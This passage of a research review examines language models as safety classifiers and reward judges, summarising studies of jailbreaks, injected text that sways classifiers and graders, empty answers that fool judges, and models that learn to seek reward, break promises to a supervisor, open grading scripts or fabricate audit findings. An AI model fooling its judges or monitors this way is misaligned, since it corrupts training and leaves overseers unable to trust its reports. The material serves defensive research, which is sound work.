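A system could instead treat sending text to a user as an action that needs permission. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes that an action should go ahead only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it, a rule close to Gallo's. Unlike the other designs, this one checks the user too. The paper proves that the rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent, provided the system records every influence accurately. The proof doesn't cover messages, and the paper notes that covering them would require a message permission for each person. The AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they don't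 show how well the system blocks harmful actions.

A company that runs a judge could define permissions of this kind so that ordinary users receive only verdicts, while safety staff can also receive examples. If an ordinary user got the judge to produce an example, the message would fail the check, because that user influenced the message and isn't entitled to examples.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that such a check has to use information from outside the model. If an authorised person and an impostor have conversations with identical text, a deterministic defence that sees only the text must treat them alike, so it either refuses the authorised person or helps the impostor. The same problem arises when the safety engineer and the attacker send a judge the same words.

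Knowing who the user is would solve only part of the problem, because the system must also check what the judge model writes. A program can't look up whether a paragraph explains a verdict or contains new harmful instructions, the way it can look up whether an account number is on a list. Unless the judge's output is limited to fixed answers, systems usually need another language model to read the paragraph and judge it.

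## Language models as safety classifiers

A safety classifier has authority only to block text or let it pass. If the surrounding software accepts only a verdict, an attacker gains nothing by getting the classifier to write a harmful example.

Attackers have a reason to target the classifier's verdict itself. If text in a harmful answer makes the classifier rate the answer as safe, the classifier is a confused deputy, like the judge that obeys an instruction in a student's essay.

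A classifier also depends on the software that acts on its output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one participant seemed to have completely defeated a guarded version of Anthropic's model Claude. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

The table compares Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and probes that read a generator's activations.

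| Classifier | Shares weights with the generator? | Output | Can the text it reads instruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | No | A label | Hardly, in one test, but text can mislead it |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No | A verdict with written reasons | Possibly, since it works by following written instructions |
| Constitutional Classifiers | No, but some started as copies of the generator | A score | Not by design, but text can mislead them |
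| Probe | Yes | A score | No, but text affects the activations |

### Models trained to return a label

Eiras and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and three similar classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, so each answer accounts for two percentage points in the table below.

| Classifier | Safe answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Missed when retold as a story | Missed in the worst of three attacks |
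|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

For the story version, another model rewrote the answers in a narrative style. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels gave each one the same label as before. The rewriting wasn't meant to deceive anyone, but HarmBench's classifier missed three times as many harmful answers in the rewritten set.

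The attacks added text to the answers. One added an instruction to rate the answer as safe. This had almost no effect, as no classifier missed more than one extra harmful answer. The classifiers did worst when the added text contained no instruction. A model trained only to label text can therefore resist instructions in that text and still be easily misled by other additions. The plain instruction did work on a general-purpose judge model, which is some evidence that specialised training helps.

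### A model that reads a written policy

If a company uses a model trained to label text, it has to collect new examples and retrain the model to change what it blocks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to avoid this. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the model reads a written policy and applies it to new text, so the company only has to edit the policy.

The model's written reasons can help a developer correct the policy, although they also mean that the model outputs more than a classification. OpenAI published the model's weights, and David Krueger, an AI safety professor whom Nolan interviewed, expects their release to help people find ways around this model and similar safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute thinks the release will lead to stronger defences in the long run.

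Singapore's government technology agency compared the model with other ways of detecting attacks on public-service chatbots. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) used 159 attack prompts and 770 harmless ones, some of which resembled attacks. The rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay |
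|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a small classifier | 84% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 46% | 9.6% | 1.00 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 1.9% | 0.53 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as a judge | 13% | 3.9% | 1.52 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash as a judge | 8% | 4.8% | 2.02 s |

The two Gemini models are general-purpose generators that received a detailed prompt for the task. Le and colleagues wrote the prompt with this kind of attack in mind, which may have favoured the Gemini models. The language models also ran without their built-in reasoning, which may have reduced the performance of a classifier designed to reason. Combining several judges produced only modest gains.

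Even with a false alarm rate of 1.9%, most of the prompts a classifier flags can be harmless if attacks are rare. Attacks made up 17% of this test but would be much rarer in most services. If 100 prompts in 100,000 were attacks, gpt-oss-safeguard would catch 74 of them at the measured rates and flag about 1,950 harmless prompts, so about 96% of flagged prompts would be harmless. A service that blocks text automatically needs a far lower false alarm rate.

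### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers came closer to this by covering a much narrower subject, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" lists the rules for permitted and restricted content. For example, it might permit explaining school chemistry but restrict advice on obtaining controlled chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write harmful and harmless requests and answers, then varied them by translating them, rewording them and applying known styles of attack. They used these examples to train one classifier that reads the user's input and another that reads the model's output. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if that probability is too high.

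In automated tests about chemical weapons, 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and less than 5% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes to this design. A single classifier reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. A classifier that uses less compute screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier. In the final version, a probe does the screening, and the service averages the probe's score with the second classifier's.

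People tried to break each version and were paid if they succeeded. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| Version | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
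| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version is clearly cheaper to run. Anthropic puts its cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model it guards. The security gain is less certain because the estimate rests on a single discovered vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different guarded models, and some differed in their questions and payments.

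Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. Both rates are low enough for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

### Probes as classifiers

A probe is cheap because the generator computes the activations anyway. If *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe's score is

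*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*,

where training sets the numbers *W* and *b*. For a generator with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

A harmful exchange can start harmlessly, but the training label applies to all of it, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens to get *z̄*ₜ, and weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ). Training then concentrates on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. Averaging also prevents one odd word from blocking an answer.

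On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks. This was nearly as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two worked better together than either alone, but Cunningham and colleagues chose how to weight them using the same test data, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

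Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal state. The recorded attacks can't show this, because the attackers weren't targeting a probe. Chua and colleagues also found that an attack using disguised requests suppressed the harm signal in two open models. The better evidence for Anthropic's claim is the final round of testing, in which people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a system that included a probe.

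### Accuracy on the results of attacks

Most developers validate a classifier on a fixed set of answers, but attacks can produce text unlike anything in that set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated attacks. People scored 6,642 of the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and those scoring 3 (partial help) or higher counted as harmful.

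The classifiers were right only slightly more often than chance on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time about one model's answers to direct requests and up to 58% of the time about another's. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. One classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a measure of how well it ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

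Accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the answer, and the subject. These factors interacted, so answers that were hard to classify when one model wrote them could be easier when another did. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the classifiers did best raised average accuracy from under 60% to 70%.

A live filter could do better than chance despite these figures, because people labelled only answers that another model judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. They judged 78% of those answers harmless. The sample therefore contains many harmless answers that look harmful to a model, and it leaves out both plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. This probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 92% accuracy that Eiras and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 on unaltered answers.

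Some of the disagreement may also come from different standards. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A classifier that looks for usable instructions would rate such an answer as safe, and that rating would be counted as an error.

The study's finding about repeated attempts is less affected by these problems. One attack collects up to 10,000 answers to each request and counts as successful if a judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 is almost certain to flag at least one in 10,000, so the attack would count as successful even if every answer were harmless. When the researchers corrected for false alarms in one set of results, this attack went from the most successful to the least.

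Attackers can get past a live filter by repetition too, retrying until it misses an attempt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company probably can't prevent every broadly effective jailbreak, but aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

### Can a model guard its own kind?

If a generator treats a harmful request as harmless, a classifier built from a similar model may make the same mistake. There is some evidence that classifiers fail together. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four classifiers were each right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that the other three all got wrong. On some requests they nearly all agreed and were mostly wrong, so a vote among them would not have helped.

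At least two of the four classifiers descend from Meta's Llama models, so common ancestry may partly explain why their errors coincide. But some answers are hard for any classifier, and some human labels are presumably wrong, which would have the same effect. Lu and colleagues give more direct evidence about ancestry. They found that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or a related model.

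For a filter, the important question is how often it misses the attacks that have already beaten the generator:

P(harm reaches the user) = P(generator writes it) × P(classifier misses it | generator wrote it)

The results from Sharma and colleagues let us estimate the last term. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and, according to Anthropic, 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that succeeded against the generator. The classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same family.

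An earlier prototype is an even closer match, because Sharma and colleagues built its classifiers from the same Claude model that the classifiers guarded. In a sample of attempts by human attackers, about 14% succeeded with safety training alone and 0.5% succeeded with the classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refuses that much will stop many attacks even if it is not very good at telling them from harmless requests. The Haiku version is better evidence because it added so few refusals.

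A narrow filter can also stop a role-switching attack, as content filters usually did with Bad Likert Judge. The filter only has to recognise the harmful text, without identifying which role the generator was playing.

Probes are another problem for the claim, since they use the generator's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores on attacks were less closely correlated between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. The probe evidently added useful information even though it shared weights with the generator.

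The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. A related model can guard a generator, at least on a narrow subject, if developers train it for that job and restrict its output. A copy without that training is probably a weaker guard. Guo and colleagues used a second copy of a model to check the first copy's answers, and it stopped fewer than half of the attacks that had succeeded against the first, although their test was very different.

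### The cost of blocking too much

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that cover a wider range of text than those in the earlier system. The classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flag a request, the service notifies the user and a less capable model answers instead. At launch this happened in just under 5% of sessions, whereas the earlier system refused 0.05% of queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference must come from the wider coverage.

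Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block. With this margin, an attack that gets past the classifiers is more likely to reach only something fairly harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupted routine coding work more often.

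The margin affects how useful the model appears. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes a company founder as saying that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

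Better rules recovered some of this loss. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but gives no rate. Axios reports that a later update was expected to cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% for some users. The classifiers for the next version, Fable 5.1, cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic expects them to trigger more often than its Opus 5 model's.

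Retraining a classifier cannot enable it to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. Anthropic handles this outside the classifier by giving approved organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards removed. Because the classifier is separate, the company can change what a user is entitled to without retraining the generator, but it needs to know who the user is. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

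### Design rules and their costs

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept only a fixed verdict or a score from the classifier | Blocked users get no explanation, so appeals need a separate process |
| Enforce the verdict in ordinary software, and test that software too | Some answers stop partway through |
| Let the classifier read the request and the answer together | About 50% more computing than the older design, unless a cheaper check screens traffic first |
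| Combine checks that make different mistakes | A probe is tied to one generator, so each new generator needs its own |
| Set the threshold using real traffic, where attacks are rare | A threshold that spares harmless users lets more attacks through |
| Test with new attacks and human labels | Hundreds of hours of skilled work, repeated as the system changes |
| Decide who is entitled to restricted text outside the classifier | The company must verify users, and people it can't verify lose access |

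If a classifier writes explanations, a developer can keep them in a private log for auditors. The log may contain harmful detail, so access to it needs a separate permission.

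## Language models as reward judges

A reward judge has more authority than a safety classifier, even if both return only a yes or a no. The judge's verdict changes the weights of the model being trained, and the changed model answers every later user.

Developers now routinely give language models this authority. Post-training turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes modern post-training as repeated rounds in which a reward model or a language-model judge scores new answers. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts. Lambert says this stage now uses more computing, on balance, than the initial training on text.

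### From a verdict to an update

Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and let *r* be the reward for that answer. Training tries to increase the expected reward:

*J* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) × *r*

where the sum covers all possible answers. The gradient ∇*J* is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises *J* fastest. The reward doesn't depend on the weights, and ∇π equals π × ∇log π, so

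∇*J* = average of [*r* × ∇log π(*y* | *x*)]

over answers that the model itself writes. The term ∇log π(*y* | *x*) is the change to the weights that makes answer *y* more likely. Training samples some answers, multiplies each one's direction by its reward, and averages the results. The formula contains no other measure of quality, so an answer that wrongly earns a reward counts as much as one that deserves it.

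Most methods first subtract the average reward, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Suppose the model writes 100 answers to one question. The judge passes 20 that are correct and two that are empty but sway it, so the average reward is 0.22.

| Answers | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passed | 20 | 1 | +0.78 |
| Empty, passed | 2 | 1 | +0.78 |
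| Failed | 78 | 0 | −0.22 |

All 22 passing answers get the same push, whether they are correct or empty. A common method described in the lecture notes *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* also divides this push by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.41, which raises it to about 1.9.

Because the method divides by the standard deviation, it pushes hardest towards the empty-answer trick on questions that the model can't answer. If two empty answers pass and the other 98 answers fail, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so each empty answer gets a push of 7.

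Nobody has to look for the trick. The model's answers vary, and those that the judge lets through become more common in the next batch. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate rule for this growth:

change in π(*y* | *x*) ≈ *η* × π(*y* | *x*) × *f*

Here *η* is the size of the training step and *f* is the answer's fitness. Fitness includes the effect of rewards for other answers, even answers to other questions, to the extent that training on them changes this one.

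Empty answers could well be fitter than correct ones. The same stock phrase can serve as an empty answer to every question, so each success reinforces it for all of them. A correct answer to one question is usually wrong for the next, so only the skill behind it carries over. If the two kinds of answer were equally fit, the 10-to-1 ratio of correct to empty answers would persist, and the empty ones would never exceed about 9% of the total.

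### A judge that passes empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across this problem when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no, which was used as a reward of 1 or 0. The judge kept accepting the model's answers as they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and came to contain only the kind of phrase that normally introduces a solution.

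The researchers then gave ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The judges also had the correct answer to each question for comparison.

| Judge | Empty answers passed, average | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
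| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A developer could easily miss this weakness because ordinary test answers are rarely blank. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that score is little evidence of how the model judges blank ones.

A model that always writes the same empty phrase earns an average reward equal to the judge's pass rate for that phrase. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B as the judge passed one such phrase about 90% of the time. A model that could solve 70% of those problems would earn more reward by writing the phrase instead.

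To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They added them to 160,000 graded answers from earlier work and trained two new judges on the combined set. The smaller one, built from Qwen2.5-7B, passed 0.1% of empty answers on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

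The fragments explain only part of this result. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the 160,000 answers alone, already passed only 1.1% of empty answers on average. The fragments mostly lowered the worst case, which had been 11.5%. The test also used a fixed list of empty answers, whereas a model in training would keep producing new ones.

Two simpler changes had mixed results. Giving Qwen2.5-72B only the answer and the reference, without the question, cut its error rate on school maths from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question anyway, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

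### Marking the answer as untrusted

A judge normally receives its grading rules and the answer it grades in one prompt. Since the instruction hierarchy ranks tool output lowest, a developer might instead present the answer as tool output. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea at FAR.AI in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* and expected it to work.

Gros and Gleave tested seven models on three judging tasks: marking maths answers right or wrong, scoring answers from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, three other models searched for text that would win a favourable verdict whatever the question. Gros and Gleave then tried the most effective text on new questions.

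In 60 comparisons, marking the answer as tool output raised the attack success rate 29 times and lowered it once. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The results for GPT-5.4 on maths grading were among the most striking:

| GPT-5.4, maths grading | Answer in the user's message | Answer as tool output |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 43% | 60% |
| Warning not to trust the answer | 2% | 63% |

A plain warning almost stopped the attacks, but it had no apparent benefit with the tool layout, even though the researchers repeated it in the tool's description.

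The successful attacks typically contained a claim that the answer had already been verified, or a false claim of authority over the judge. Gros and Gleave speculate that models trust a claim of verification more when it comes from a tool, because tools usually return facts in training, such as search results or program output. A message role is supposed to show both where text came from and how far to trust it, but a single tag can't show both when some tools are reliable and others aren't.

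This explanation seems plausible because the hierarchy ranks instructions, and a claim that an answer is correct isn't an instruction, so a judge can believe it without disobeying anyone. The results also complicate Ye and colleagues' finding that tags barely change how a model represents text, because the tags clearly changed these judges' verdicts, usually for the worse.

The effect isn't universal. With a warning in place, the tool layout reduced the success rate of attacks on the maths grading of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, from 34% to 15%. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the tool-layout attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate on maths fell from 97% to 27%. A new search against the reasoning version might have found better attacks.

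### One model as writer and judge

A developer can save the cost of a second model by having a model score its own answers. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta did this with Llama 2 70B. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, then was trained to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from about 10% to 20%. But another language model judged those comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect learning to write answers that language models rate highly.

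The same year, Jane Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise essays in response to scores from the same model, without changing any weights. The scores rose, but human readers saw no matching improvement. The gap between the scores and the readers' judgments depended partly on whether the writer and the judge shared the same conversation history.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives a small example in which the answerer and the judge share both weights and a conversation. A model with two billion weights answered questions, mostly about itself, and after each answer gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Training rewarded answers that came before high ratings, so anything in an answer that led the model to rate it highly became more common. Training did not directly reward the model for giving higher ratings.

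In one of the 60 runs, the model ended up writing in its answers that they deserved full marks. A student could try the same trick by writing a grade into an essay, but here no person devised it. Other runs drifted towards claims of bliss, political loyalty or strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project. The experiment has no separate judge for comparison, so the lack of criteria may explain the drift as well as the shared weights do.

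A specific task and a more careful reward don't necessarily prevent the problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

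They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this proved more robust. They also had to include models with nothing to hide, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When such models made up half of the training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more powerful Opus 4.6. Gros and Gleave also found that judges were hardest to manipulate when comparing two answers. This may be partly because the attacker didn't know whether its answer would appear first or second.

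### Learning to please the grader

A model can exploit a judge without representing it in any way. It can write an empty phrase purely out of habit, because the judge happened to reward that phrase. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that.

This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

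1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

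The documents described only what each party liked, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour of an AI in the text.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They began with coding habits that have no right answer, such as using single or double quotation marks. Models from later stages sided with the grader more, averaged over 14 coding tests. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so they hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

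In a later test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward finishing | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it expected the grader to reward honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like an improvement.

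The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and on three of four tests it failed to identify the model that favoured users. The blogger vigji's replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), found no such increase in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the trait.

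Researchers have begun to work out when reward-seeking emerges. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a run includes 10,000 rewarded attempts, split equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn at most 1,000 rewards if there are 10 environments, and at most 10 if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards in every environment, however many there are. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

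If real training works this way, developers face a difficulty. They usually remove a narrow trick by training on more varied tasks, which should help against an empty phrase that fools one judge but may favour a model that studies whichever judge it has.

### Protecting the reward

A separate judge avoids the mistakes that a writer and judge share when they have the same weights. The judge can still make its own mistakes, and the writer can learn to exploit those during training too. The empty answers also fooled judges from several companies, so separation of duty between two judges wouldn't reliably catch them.

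A reward judge also needs a lower error rate than a filter. A pair of judges that passed an empty answer only 1% of the time would make a respectable filter. But if the pair were used to assign rewards, those rare passes would still make the empty answer the only one that training encouraged on questions where nothing else passes.

Hiding the judge's instructions helps against a person who gets one attempt, but it helps much less during training, because the model being trained learns from verdicts and doesn't need to see the rules behind them. In the example at the start of this section, 100 verdicts carry up to 76 bits about what the judge accepts, and a training run contains many such batches.

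Some models also look for the grading rules. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 versions from the same training run opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of attempts. Telling the model in the prompt not to look would work only if the model complied. Keeping the script on a machine the model can't reach is an ordinary access control, which the model can't get around with persuasive text.

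Subramanian found that reference answers help a judge with mathematics, but Zhao and colleagues' judge had a reference answer every time and still rewarded blank responses. A reference answer protects the reward only if the judge compares the response with it.

A program can do the checking instead, as in Guo and colleagues' training on the instruction hierarchy, but programs also make mistakes. On a benchmark of graded answers, a rule-based maths checker was right 67% of the time, compared with 96% for o1, perhaps because a correct answer can be written in many forms.

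A model can also exploit a program that checks its work. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. No program can check the quality of an essay or a piece of advice.

### Testing whether the verdict depends on the reference

A developer can check whether a judge uses its reference answer by giving the judge a false one. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, grade each answer twice, first against the true reference and then against an unrelated one.

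| True reference | False reference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Correct answer |
| Pass | Pass | Attack |
| Fail | Either | Wrong answer |

An honest answer should pass only the first time, so an answer that passes both times has passed for some reason other than being correct. Liu and colleagues call this a blind attack, which they define as one where the verdict doesn't depend on the true answer once the question and the submitted answer are fixed. Blank answers that pass whatever the reference is would fit this definition.

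The evaluation used 600 questions, with correct answers, wrong answers, and attacks that only reworded the question. With ordinary grading, the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 96% of the time and against o1 almost every time. Adding the method's second grading raised overall accuracy from 67% to 96% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 99% for o1. The method worked poorly with weaker judges. With the second grading, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 20% of correct answers, partly because it sometimes returned no verdict.

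These figures probably overstate both the problem and how well the solution works. The ordinary grading prompt told the judge to pass a response that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The second prompt told the judge to return a pass for a rephrased question, so the method was partly a detector for the one attack in the test. The underlying idea doesn't depend on those prompts, but the experiment gives little evidence about how well the method would catch other attacks.

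The check also doubles the number of verdicts and needs a reference answer. It can't detect a wrong answer that passes because it closely resembles the correct one, since that answer would fail against an unrelated reference. If a developer included the check in the reward, training would favour answers that fool the judge in the first grading but not in the second. The check may be more useful outside the reward, as an occasional audit that stops training when too many answers pass both times.

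The same difficulty affects any monitor whose verdict feeds into the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, instead confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

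In their experiments, deleting these weights could also remove cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also needs a monitor that detects at least some of the cheating, whereas the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run was accepting the empty answers.
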